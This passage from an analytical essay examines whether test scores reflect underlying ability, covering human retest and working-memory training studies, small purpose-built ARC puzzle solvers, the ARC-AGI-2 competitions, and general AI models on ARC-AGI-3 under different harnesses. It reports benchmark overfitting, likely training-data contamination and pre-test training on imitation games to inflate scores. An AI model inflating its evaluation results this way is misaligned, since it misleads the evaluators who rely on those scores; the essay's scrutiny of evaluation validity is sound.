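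Jan te Nijenhuis, Annelies van Vianen and Henk van der Flier (2007) found, in 64 studies with almost 27,000 people, that the higher a test's loading on the general factor, the less people gained by retaking it. If practice raised general ability, the gains should instead be largest on the tests that best reflect it. They put the correlation at −1 after corrections. That is surely too strong, but the estimate would have to be very far off to support a gain in general ability.

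### Training working memory

Retesting is a crude form of practice, and a better-designed exercise might improve the ability itself. The most popular target for such training was working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Across people, working memory correlates strongly with fluid intelligence (about 0.7 after correcting for measurement error), so psychologists had reason to hope that training it would improve fluid intelligence too.

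In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi, Martin Buschkuehl, John Jonides and Walter Perrig reported that practicing a memory task raised scores on abstract reasoning puzzles. About half of their 70 young adults practiced the task, called dual n-back, for around 25 minutes a day. They watched a square jump around a screen while listening to a series of letters, and had to respond whenever the position or the letter matched the one *n* steps earlier. The program raised *n* as they improved. After 8 to 19 days, their scores on a matrix test had risen by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for the people who had not trained. The difference is equivalent to six IQ points, and those who trained for longer gained more.

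The study's comparison group did nothing between the two tests, so its members had less reason to expect to improve or to try hard the second time. David Moody pointed out in 2009 that participants had only ten minutes for a test that normally takes 45, so most cannot have reached the hard items. The group that trained for the shortest time also took a different matrix test from the others, which makes the trend across training lengths hard to interpret.

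Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) corrected most of these flaws. They randomly assigned just over 70 young adults to 20 sessions of dual n-back, 20 sessions of a visual search task that also got harder as people improved, or no training. Everyone took 17 ability tests before, halfway through and afterwards, including several of fluid intelligence, so the result did not depend on one kind of puzzle. People got much better at the task they had practiced, but dual n-back did not improve their scores on any of the ability tests. But only 24 people completed the dual n-back training, too few to rule out a small benefit.

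Meta-analyses can pool enough participants to detect a small training effect. Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme (2013) combined 23 studies and found that people improved on working-memory tasks similar to those they had trained on, but found no convincing evidence of benefits for reasoning, reading or arithmetic. Jacky Au, Jaeggi and colleagues replied with a meta-analysis of 20 n-back studies in which training raised fluid intelligence scores by 0.24 standard deviations. A much larger analysis by Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) included 145 comparisons. Training improved nonverbal reasoning scores by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with doing nothing, but by only about 0.05, less than one IQ point, compared with doing another activity.

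Memory training should work equally well whatever the comparison group does, but its benefit nearly disappears when that group is also given something to do. This suggests that much of the benefit came from motivation and expectations. Some people may still benefit, or much longer training might work, but there is little evidence for either.

An analogy from Flynn fits these results. People with springy legs tend to be good at both sprinting and the high jump, so performance in the two events correlates, but a generation that takes up sprinting will get faster without jumping any higher. Similarly, a correlation of 0.7 between working memory and fluid intelligence doesn't imply that training one will improve the other.

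### Ranking people and measuring progress

Suppose that a matrix test correlates 0.7 with the general factor, and that a random half of the people who take it have practiced enough to gain 15 points each, three times the usual retest gain. Their general ability is unchanged. The average score goes up by 7.5 points, all of it misleading. Practice also makes the ranking less accurate, because some people now score higher than others for no reason to do with ability. In standard deviations, the variance of the scores rises from 1 to 1 + ¼ = 1.25, and the correlation with the general factor becomes

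0.7 ÷ √1.25 = 0.63

So the test still ranks people nearly as well as before. If everyone had practiced equally, the average would have risen by the full 15 points and the correlation would have stayed at 0.7. Good validity at one time is therefore no evidence that a rise in scores reflects a rise in ability.

Practice distorts the ranking less in this example than it could, because human gains level off after a few attempts. If practice could add 60 points for half the people, the correlation would fall to 0.31. This risk is greater for AI systems that developers train specifically for the puzzles. The human ranking can also deteriorate for other reasons. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that in Austria between 2005 and 2018, scores rose while the correlations between different tests weakened. If that continues, a high score on one kind of test will be a weaker predictor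 of a person's other abilities.

### The case that part of the gain is real

Flynn always thought the generational gains had some value. He argued that people had become much better at solving problems on the spot without a rule learned in advance, and at reasoning about hypotheticals and abstractions. Those skills are useful in research, and someone could be better at them without having a higher general factor.

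Economists have evidence that employers value reasoning skills. In a column for CEPR, a European network of economists, Santiago Hermo and colleagues describe Swedish men born between 1962 and 1975, who all took the same tests when they enlisted. Logical reasoning scores rose by 4.4 percentile points over those years, while vocabulary scores fell. Over the same period, reasoning became more valuable in the labor market relative to vocabulary. In the economists' model, changes in what employers paid for the two skills explain 37% of the gain in reasoning. Parents came to regard reasoning as more important than knowledge, and school curricula also shifted toward reasoning. If this is right, part of the Flynn effect is a skill that families and schools cultivated because it had become more useful.

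The pay data can't establish this alone, because they compare men born in the same year. Men with higher reasoning scores earned more than their contemporaries, but that would also be true if the average had risen entirely because people became more familiar with tests. The extra pay that came with each point of reasoning fell from one cohort to the next. Hermo and colleagues attribute this fall to the skill becoming more plentiful, but it would also happen if the scores had come to depend more on skills that only the test requires.

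Schooling probably teaches people to reason better in some ways without making them better at everything. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises test scores by one to five IQ points. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary had earlier studied about 1,100 Scots who had been tested at ages 11 and 70, and found that more education was associated with better performance on particular tests but not with higher general intelligence.

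Stronger evidence would require a change that raised puzzle scores for some people but not for similar others, such as a school reform that reached some districts years before the rest. Researchers could check whether the affected children also did better on unfamiliar types of reasoning tests, and whether more of them later published research or patented inventions. They would also need to separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of the extra science the children learned at school. A reform that taught only abstract puzzles would best separate the two, and Flynn's example of American schools suggests that schools have already tried something close to this.

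## Small AI systems built to solve ARC puzzles

People who practice a matrix test stop improving after a few attempts. AI developers can raise scores much further by building a program that only solves one kind of puzzle and continuing to train it. Some ARC solvers built this way have a few million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or fewer, while the largest language models have around a trillion. These small solvers take in and produce only colored grids, so they can't read a paper, propose an experiment or write up a result. If such a solver scores well, a high score isn't enough to show research ability.

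### How a solver gets from three examples to an answer

An ARC puzzle might have three examples, in each of which a blue patch drops to the bottom of the grid. Three examples are far too few to train a neural network, so the developer makes more by altering the puzzle. Turning every grid a quarter turn clockwise gives another valid puzzle, in which the blue patch slides to the left edge. Swapping blue and red throughout gives another, in which a red patch drops. A grid has eight orientations, counting mirror images, and its colors can be swapped in many ways. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, a blog post about one such solver, Mithil Vakde describes combining 8 orientations with 100 color swaps to get 800 versions of a puzzle.

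The network then trains on these versions, which usually include versions of the test puzzles' own examples. Developers call training on those examples test-time training, and it does not use the hidden answers. Training adjusts the parameters until the network turns the example inputs into the example outputs. Developers hope it will then apply the same rule to the test input.

Some solvers also revise each answer repeatedly. The Tiny Recursive Model starts with an encoded puzzle, a first answer and a block of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, using the puzzle and the current answer, and then uses them to update the answer. It can repeat this cycle 16 times, which may correct errors in the first answer. In its review of that year's competition, ARC Prize (2025) calls such cycles refinement loops and describes them as the central theme of the year's progress.

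Finally, the solver answers many versions of the test input, turns each answer the right way up, restores the colors, and submits the two most common grids. This works because wrong answers tend to vary from version to version. If 30 out of 100 versions lead to the correct grid and no wrong grid appears more than ten times, the correct grid is the most common answer even though most of the answers are wrong.

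Most of these systems' scores come from test-time training and the use of many candidate answers. *arc tiny transformer models*, the documentation for a set of small networks, reports that one with 50 million parameters solved 9.0% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 when it answered directly. With test-time training and 128 candidate answers per puzzle, it solved 47.75%, and pooling answers from three separately adapted copies raised this to 51.5%. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) reports that voting multiplied its network's score on hidden tasks by 2.6 and that test-time training multiplied it by a further 3.

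### Four networks and their scores

The table gives the size, scores and running costs of four small networks, as ARC Prize or the developers reported them. Some scores are for public tasks and others for hidden ones, so small differences between them mean little.

| Solver | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Computing time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 41% (32% on hidden tasks) | 2% | no figure |
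| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus puzzle labels | 45% | 8% | about three days on four high-end chips |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card |
| Vakde's transformer | no figure | 44% | 7% | $0.67 in total, including training |

Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. Its two linked modules were modeled on the brain. The model attracted wide attention because it needed only 1,000 training tasks. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how the ARC Prize Foundation then retested the model and removed parts of it one by one. The hidden-task scores in the table come from a summary of that work, *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*.

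The two modules mattered very little, since an ordinary network of similar size did almost as well. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two studies that reached the same conclusion. The refinement loop mattered a lot, especially during training. The altered copies of puzzles also mattered a lot, though 300 copies were enough, compared with the 1,000 the original team had used. Practice on other puzzles helped only slightly, and the foundation attributes most of the score to the network memorizing solutions to the specific evaluation tasks, which it had learned from their examples. If practice on some puzzles helps a solver so little with others, there is no reason to expect its skill to carry over to research. The same design can learn hard Sudoku, but only by training a separate network on Sudoku.

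Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two modules with a single smaller network, the Tiny Recursive Model, and won the foundation's $50,000 first prize for papers in 2025. The figure of 7 million parameters is somewhat misleading, because the model also learns a label for each puzzle, a list of numbers that it combines with the grids. Vakde estimates that with these labels it trains more than 300 million numbers. In a later post, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde objects that this makes the model more like a lookup table. There is good evidence for that view, since the published model solves no puzzles when it is given a blank or random label instead of the right one. It therefore has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can solve the puzzle, whereas a person can work out the rule by looking at them.

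According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), by McGovern, this training takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples in each. Examples are therefore presented about 576 million times, most of them as altered copies, whereas a person usually sees three examples.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts from random parameters for every puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It is trained to find the shortest description of the puzzle. Describing three grids cell by cell takes far more information than stating a rule such as "the blue patch drops", so a network that has to describe the examples briefly tends to capture the rule. It can then fill in the missing grid. Chollet's 2019 formula also relies on the lengths of the shortest programs, an idea that CompressARC approximates in practice.

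Vakde's network is a plain transformer, the standard design for language models, and has no refinement loop. Vakde takes the network's score as evidence that the loop isn't needed, which seems right at this level of performance. The score did depend on how the network represented the puzzles. Vakde gave each cell a row, a column and a layer, so that matching cells of the input and output lined up. When Vakde numbered the cells in a single line instead, the score fell from 44% to 24%, and removing the puzzle labels had the same effect. Nearly half the score thus depended on a person's choice about how to present the grids.

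Training on each puzzle separately lowered the score to 20%, the same as CompressARC's, so small solvers may gain something from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation found that other puzzles hardly helped the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but that comparison was different because the foundation still trained the model on all the evaluation puzzles together.

The best result for a network of this kind is close to that of an average person. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, treated the puzzles as pictures and trained a standard image-processing network only on ARC data. *Solving ARC with a Vision Transformer* (2025) gives its score as 60.4%. The online workers in the New York University study averaged 64.2%, but they had three attempts and the network had two. Any of those workers could also have followed written instructions or learned to use a microscope, while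 the network could only produce more grids. The same score therefore reflects very different abilities in people and solvers, which means that ARC lacks measurement invariance between them.

### A symbolic program that also finds equations

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a small solver with no neural network. It searches for the shortest program that accounts for the examples. It evolves this program by altering candidates and keeping the better ones, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. People can read the resulting program and check why it gave its answer.

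AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 (13.33%). It needed 30 seconds of processor time per task, which cost $0.000035, so it could attempt all 240 hidden tasks for less than one cent. Combined with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

Case and Danger call ARC "science in miniature", and they tested the comparison with a second version of the program, AlexNot-ODE. This version takes a few noisy measurements of a quantity that changes over time and looks for a differential equation, which describes how fast the quantity changes. For a cooling cup of coffee, the equation would be that the rate of cooling is proportional to the difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's. AlexNot-ODE recovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business.

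No other small solver has done anything as close to research. Finding a simple law in untidy data is part of science, and the same method worked for grids and equations. But the equations were already known, and people had to build a separate version of the program to find them. People also chose the systems to study, the quantities to measure and the mathematical operations the program could combine. AlexNot-ODE therefore covers the step from data to hypothesis, while people choose the question.

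AlexNot's 16 solved puzzles were no reason to expect that it could handle equations. NVARC scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 and has no comparable result outside the puzzles. Someone who had read AlexNot's code could have expected this ability, because a search for short descriptions can work on many kinds of data.

### The ARC-AGI-2 competitions of 2025 and 2026

The small networks in the table did badly on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation's yearly competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest website, show how larger purpose-built systems do on it. Entrants submit a complete system, which must solve hidden tasks offline within fixed computing limits.

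The 2025 competition had 1,455 teams. The winner, NVARC, solved 24.03% of the tasks at about $0.20 per task, ahead of the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company NVIDIA built NVARC, which relied heavily on a pretrained language model. NVIDIA describes the system as a fine-tuned version of a model with 4 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the core of the Tiny Recursive Model. According to ARC Prize, NVARC combined a model that continued to train at test time with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. Vahdati and colleagues note that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic training examples to reach 24%.

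The foundation announced the 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25% and that four teams passed the foundation's target of 85%. *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the same score and says that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The rules in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* guaranteed that prize to the top score because this was the benchmark's last year in the contest.

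Neither news report says whether Chen's system contains a pretrained language model, but the winning code is open source, so anyone can check. Entries are tested offline, which prevents them from sending puzzles to a company's model over the internet, but a team can include a downloaded model, as NVIDIA's did. For now, the best indication of what a system can do without a pretrained language model is a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, which scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the 2025 winner's score and far below Chen's, but the scores are only loosely comparable. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), the public leaderboard and the final ranking use different sets of 120 hidden tasks.

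A language model tuned for puzzles may still be able to write or program a little, so a model with a high score could also have some broader skill. Networks that start from random parameters have no earlier training in writing or programming, which makes them a clearer counterexample to the idea that puzzle scores predict research ability.

Much of the rise in the winning score from 24% to 91% in one year reflects what people learned about the puzzles, so it doesn't mean that the winning systems became almost four times as good at research. All the winning solutions from 2025 were public, and 8,466 teams took part across the two 2026 competitions, one on ARC-AGI-2 and one on ARC-AGI-3. Chen and Tufa Labs finished first and second on ARC-AGI-2 and took the top two places in reverse order on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that the developers' skill had a large effect on the scores. Designing a winning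 solver is research, but people did it, even if AI tools helped them.

Chollet and colleagues had expected something like this in January 2026, when they wrote that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, while greater efficiency still required new scientific ideas. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. This suggests that the foundation does not take a score of 91% on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that a system can invent things.

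### Prior knowledge and practice

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so a score counts as evidence of intelligence only if the test holds prior knowledge and experience fixed. A solver that needed hundreds of thousands of practice puzzles has shown skill but not much efficiency. On this view, the solvers don't undermine Chollet's measure, just as a heavily coached student doesn't undermine the idea of mathematical talent.

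The reply is a sound defense of the definition, but it would defend the published scores only if they were measured with prior knowledge and practice held fixed, and for the most part they weren't.

The competition hides its tasks and limits how much computing a system can use during the test, but McGovern points out that entrants may use as much computing as they like to train a model before submitting it. This is a large loophole, because the test allows only about 1/32 of the computing that the Tiny Recursive Model's full training would require. Entrants can also build their own knowledge into the system. For example, they can tell a solver that a rotated puzzle is still a valid puzzle, which it would otherwise have to learn.

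The foundation's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task as a measure of efficiency. Cost is useful to know, but it doesn't measure prior knowledge or practice. AlexNot costs very little per task partly because people wrote useful knowledge into it. Vakde adds that the costs for language models exclude their original training, so a company can spend any amount beforehand on making the test puzzles familiar and still appear efficient. Cost per task is also hard to interpret for networks that train on all the test puzzles together, because dividing the total cost by the number of puzzles doesn't show how much each puzzle helped with the others.

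The foundation acknowledged part of this problem in its 2025 review, where it wrote that systems could overfit even a well-designed benchmark if the public and hidden tasks were too similar and developers had trained on a lot of public data. It believed this was happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. When the foundation gave puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think as plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colors, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colors for those numbers, so the model had probably seen many ARC puzzles in training.

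So the reply applies well to NVARC, which had a pretrained language model and many synthetic puzzles, but less well to the smallest solvers. The Tiny Recursive Model was trained on 576 million puzzle presentations, but Chollet's formula counts new information, and a few lines of code can produce all the rotated copies from the originals. By that standard, the model's experience is much closer to the public puzzles alone, which anyone can learn from.

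CompressARC is even harder to dismiss because it trains on no other puzzles and learns only from the same few examples that a person gets. Liao and Gu built in the assumption that orientation and color make no difference, but a young child knows more than this about objects and space. CompressARC therefore meets Chollet's conditions far better than most systems on the leaderboard. It solves a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks but can do nothing else.

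Chollet could answer that his formula averages over a range of tasks, and that a system confined to colored grids is efficient over a very narrow range. That seems correct, but it means that even if the foundation could hold prior knowledge and practice perfectly fixed, a high score would not be evidence of research ability unless the system could also take on other kinds of tasks. CompressARC scored only 20%, however, and nobody has yet built a solver that scores high with so little preparation. If reaching 90% with that little preparation turned out to require a much more general system, such a score would be better evidence of research ability than any published so far.

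Nor do the solvers show that puzzle scores are useless for comparing general models. Imagine a group of general models whose puzzle scores correlate 0.8 with research ability (an invented figure), with both measured in standard deviations. Now add an equal number of solvers with the same average and spread of puzzle scores but no research ability, and let the average general model be two standard deviations above them in research ability. The solvers contribute nothing to the covariance, the extent to which the two quantities vary together, so it halves to 0.4. The variance of research ability goes up from 1 to 1.5, because of the gap between the two groups. The correlation for the whole collection is

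0.4 ÷ √1.5 = 0.33

The scores rank the general models as well as before, but someone who didn't know which systems were purpose-built would make much worse predictions from them.

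## General AI models on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Unlike small solvers such as CompressARC, which can only solve puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model. In July 2026 it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of interactive games. That was a record for an AI model, but ordinary people do far better. Yet the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and concerns networks that stay in one piece when any single link is removed. It states that every such network has a collection of closed loops that together use each link exactly twice.

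GPT-5.6 Sol did well on the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, which involve finding hidden rules in grids. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of official scores, lists the GPT-5.6 models at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Why did a model that could solve these puzzles and settle an old problem in mathematics do so badly at the simple games in ARC-AGI-3?

### The games and the scoring

An ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player sees only colored shapes and has to discover that some are dangerous. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in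 earlier ones.

The player therefore has to decide what evidence to gather, which a matrix puzzle or an ARC grid never requires. Someone who suspects that a certain block opens a door can push the block and see what happens. Each such experiment costs a move, and the score depends on the number of moves. For every level that a model finishes, the foundation calculates

level score = (moves people needed ÷ moves the model needed)²

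If people need 20 moves to finish a level and a model needs 40, the model scores (20/40)² = 25% on that level. With 25 moves, it would score 64%. The square is meant to penalize trial and error. A model that needs fewer moves than people can score at most 115% on a level. The foundation stops a model after five times as many moves as people needed, 100 in this example, so a finished level scores at least 4%. An unfinished level scores nothing.

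Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth contributes 5/15. A model that finished only the first level of every such game, as quickly as people do, would score 6.7%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's July score.

The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human move count used for comparison is roughly the median among people who finished the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records of these sessions that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. By that estimate, a model that scores 50% does about as well as the average tester, and a score near 100% is well above average.

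Only moves made in the game count toward the score, so a model can reason for an hour before a move, or try a thousand moves in its own simulation, without lowering its score. The foundation chose this rule to measure how much experience a player needs to learn a game, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence. The rule also favors players that can compute a lot between moves.

### Scores from March to December

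When the foundation launched the benchmark in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among general models, with 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. These models mostly failed to finish the first level, or finished it after many wasted moves.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before. It also translated games into algebraic notation and wrote equations for reflections. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that kept the model's reasoning between moves.

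The second harness, the Provider Adapter, uses whatever memory features the model's developer offers. The table gives the main models' scores on both harnesses, all on the 55 games that the foundation reserves for testing commercial models.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | no figure |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | no figure |
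| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | no figure | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

From October onwards, the standard scores come from Faisal's report on the foundation's December 4 announcement, and the scores in the last column come from the foundation's results page. That page does not label the harness, but its scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon match those Faisal gives for the adapter, so its scores for Fable 5.2 and Carbon are presumably adapter scores too.

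The choice of harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Fable 5.2 leads by eleven points on the standard harness but trails both Astra models on the adapter. The adapter scores are within three points of each other, so they are nearly useless for telling the best models apart.

The standard scores are less precise than they look. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. If a model's results on individual games have a standard deviation of 40 points (an invented but plausible figure), its average over 55 games has a standard error of 40 ÷ √55, or about 5 points. Luck could then easily explain the gap between 62.7% and 70.3%, but not the gap between 49.8% and 81.2%.

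GPT-6 Astra is now more efficient than people by ARC Prize's measure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and on its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

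### Two memory settings

OpenAI attributes the low July score to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. GPT-5.6 Sol reasons before each move, then sends a short reply containing the move and perhaps some notes. The harness passed on only the reply, so at the next move the model had a record of what it had done but not the plan behind it, and had to work out the game again.

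The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures, even at one character per cell. People need about 50 moves to finish the sixth level of one public game, so by the end of a level that long, the model's record would no longer include the beginning.

OpenAI ran the games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, summarizes a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

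OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the foundation has since found an even larger difference, in percentage points, with GPT-6 Astra. The foundation's tests also show how the missing memory lowers scores. On the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% on the low reasoning setting to 62.7% on the highest. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. A model that keeps its earlier conclusions needs little reasoning for each move because it doesn't have to work them out again.

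Memory explains only part of the low scores. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that they might disappear once models had better memory. But GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average person with both settings. The best score on the standard harness also rose from 7.8% to 81.2% between July and November, although that harness still does not preserve private reasoning.

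Scores have risen partly because newer models take better notes. The standard harness carries forward whatever a model writes in its replies, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used this to keep a compact record of the game in its own notation. In a game with extending arms, for example, it wrote down each arm's length, the coordinates of the button that controlled it, and the order in which to extend and retract the arms. Recording important conclusions where they won't be lost is also useful in research, although scientists rarely have to do it after every measurement.

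### Harnesses that turn the rules into a program

Other developers gave the models much more help. The best known of their harnesses is Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a program and test them. According to its launch announcement, as quoted by westurner on a programmers' forum, Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

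In the general method, the harness saves every picture and move, and the model uses this record to write a program that predicts the next picture from the current picture and a move. The model then tests the program on the moves made so far. For example, if the program makes a block slide until it reaches a wall, but the block once stopped beside a red cell, the prediction for that move is wrong and the model has to change the rule. Once the program reproduces the whole record, the model can use it to search for a series of moves that wins the level, and then play only those moves. Moves simulated during the search don't count toward the total.

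ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several more harnesses of this kind with scores of 99% or above on the public games. One of them, Retrodict, does not let the model make another move until its proposed rules account for everything recorded so far. The developers reported these scores themselves, and anyone can study the public games in advance. Having a model write code about the game does not guarantee a high score. DreamTeam and Polyphony, two other harnesses that do this, scored 38.1% and 19.8%.

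It may not be necessary either. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, bases its harness on research called PRO-LONG, in which the model keeps a log of its moves and searches it for whatever it needs. According to the toolkit's blog, this scored about as well as Schema while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for model use. An earlier agent that scored 99% combined programmed rules, regular simplification of the program and exact checks against the record, but Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, acknowledges that its results did not show which of these mattered. All these systems have a complete, searchable memory.

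On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the standard harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 95.35% with Schema. Its parameters and knowledge of graph theory were the same each time. Predicting research ability from the score alone would therefore give three different predictions for the same model.

Research ability also depends on the harness. A model would do worse mathematics if its harness deleted its reasoning every few minutes while it worked on a proof. People who use a model for research normally let it keep its reasoning, and often let it run programs too. Scores from a similar harness are therefore a better guide to how well it will do. A score of 13.3% from the standard harness is very weak evidence of how well a model will do when it keeps its reasoning.

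### Reasons for a common harness

The foundation has kept its standard harness partly to make scores comparable. The harness gives all models the same minimal interface. If every company used its own software, a difference in scores could reflect the software. The foundation also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

The foundation's main worry is that developers will build their own problem-solving into the harness. The launch paper describes a harness from Duke University whose designers had seen three of the public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. The harness supplied a strategy that fitted some games, and the model could not find one for the rest. As an extreme example, the foundation released a harness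 that replays human players' moves and scores 100% on the public games. The foundation also tested people without special tools or advice, and wants to test models the same way.

These are good reasons to keep Schema off the official leaderboard, or at least to list it separately, but weaker reasons to delete a model's reasoning. OpenAI's two settings contain no information about the games, and the company built them for ordinary users. The foundation predicted in its own paper that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the developers' products. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. This began outside the models, and OpenAI later built it into o1. Retained reasoning is already in the product, so by this argument it should count as part of the model.

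The foundation has largely accepted this since September. It now reports both scores, describing one as a comparison of models through a shared interface and the other as a measure of how well a model performs with the features its developer made for it. Reporting both is better than choosing one. The second score is usually the relevant one for predicting research ability, but it no longer separates the leading models.

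Neither harness can rule out special preparation before the test. The launch paper warns that a company could train a model on many imitation games, which would raise its score without improving it at anything else. The foundation had found signs of something like this with its older grid puzzles. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, the foundation mentions no such signs but also describes no check for them. A purpose-built system from Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56% on a separate set of hidden games.

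### The games and the mathematical proofs

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said that the benchmark's games and real-world tasks both involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. According to Faisal, ARC Prize said in December that AI had shown in 2026 that it could work through open problems exhaustively once people had formalized them. Its two examples were OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude. In ARC Prize's view, these proofs draw on the same capabilities as ARC-AGI-3, which are goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration.

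If this is right, a high score on the games should be a good sign of research ability, at least in mathematics. This is somewhat plausible, since a long proof requires planning and memory, and a mathematician explores when trying a lemma that may lead nowhere. The models that now do well on the games also come from the companies whose models have proved famous conjectures.

That last point is weak, because almost every score rose in 2026. The July case is more informative, because the proof came before the high score. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved a conjecture that had been open for about fifty years, even though it could barely get past the first level of most games. Anyone using the scores to judge which models could do original mathematics would have ruled it out.

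The foundation could answer that the model already had the necessary skills and that the harness hid them. OpenAI's experiment partly supports this. Mathematics also suits such a model better than the standard harness did, since the model can work through a proof in one long stretch without having its reasoning deleted. But if the harness hid the skills, the July score did not measure them. This defense also doesn't explain why the model scored only 38.3% with its memory restored. That is below the score of the average member of the public, who could not have begun to prove the conjecture. Schema then raised the same model's score to 95.35%, but with a method of work that people had designed for it.

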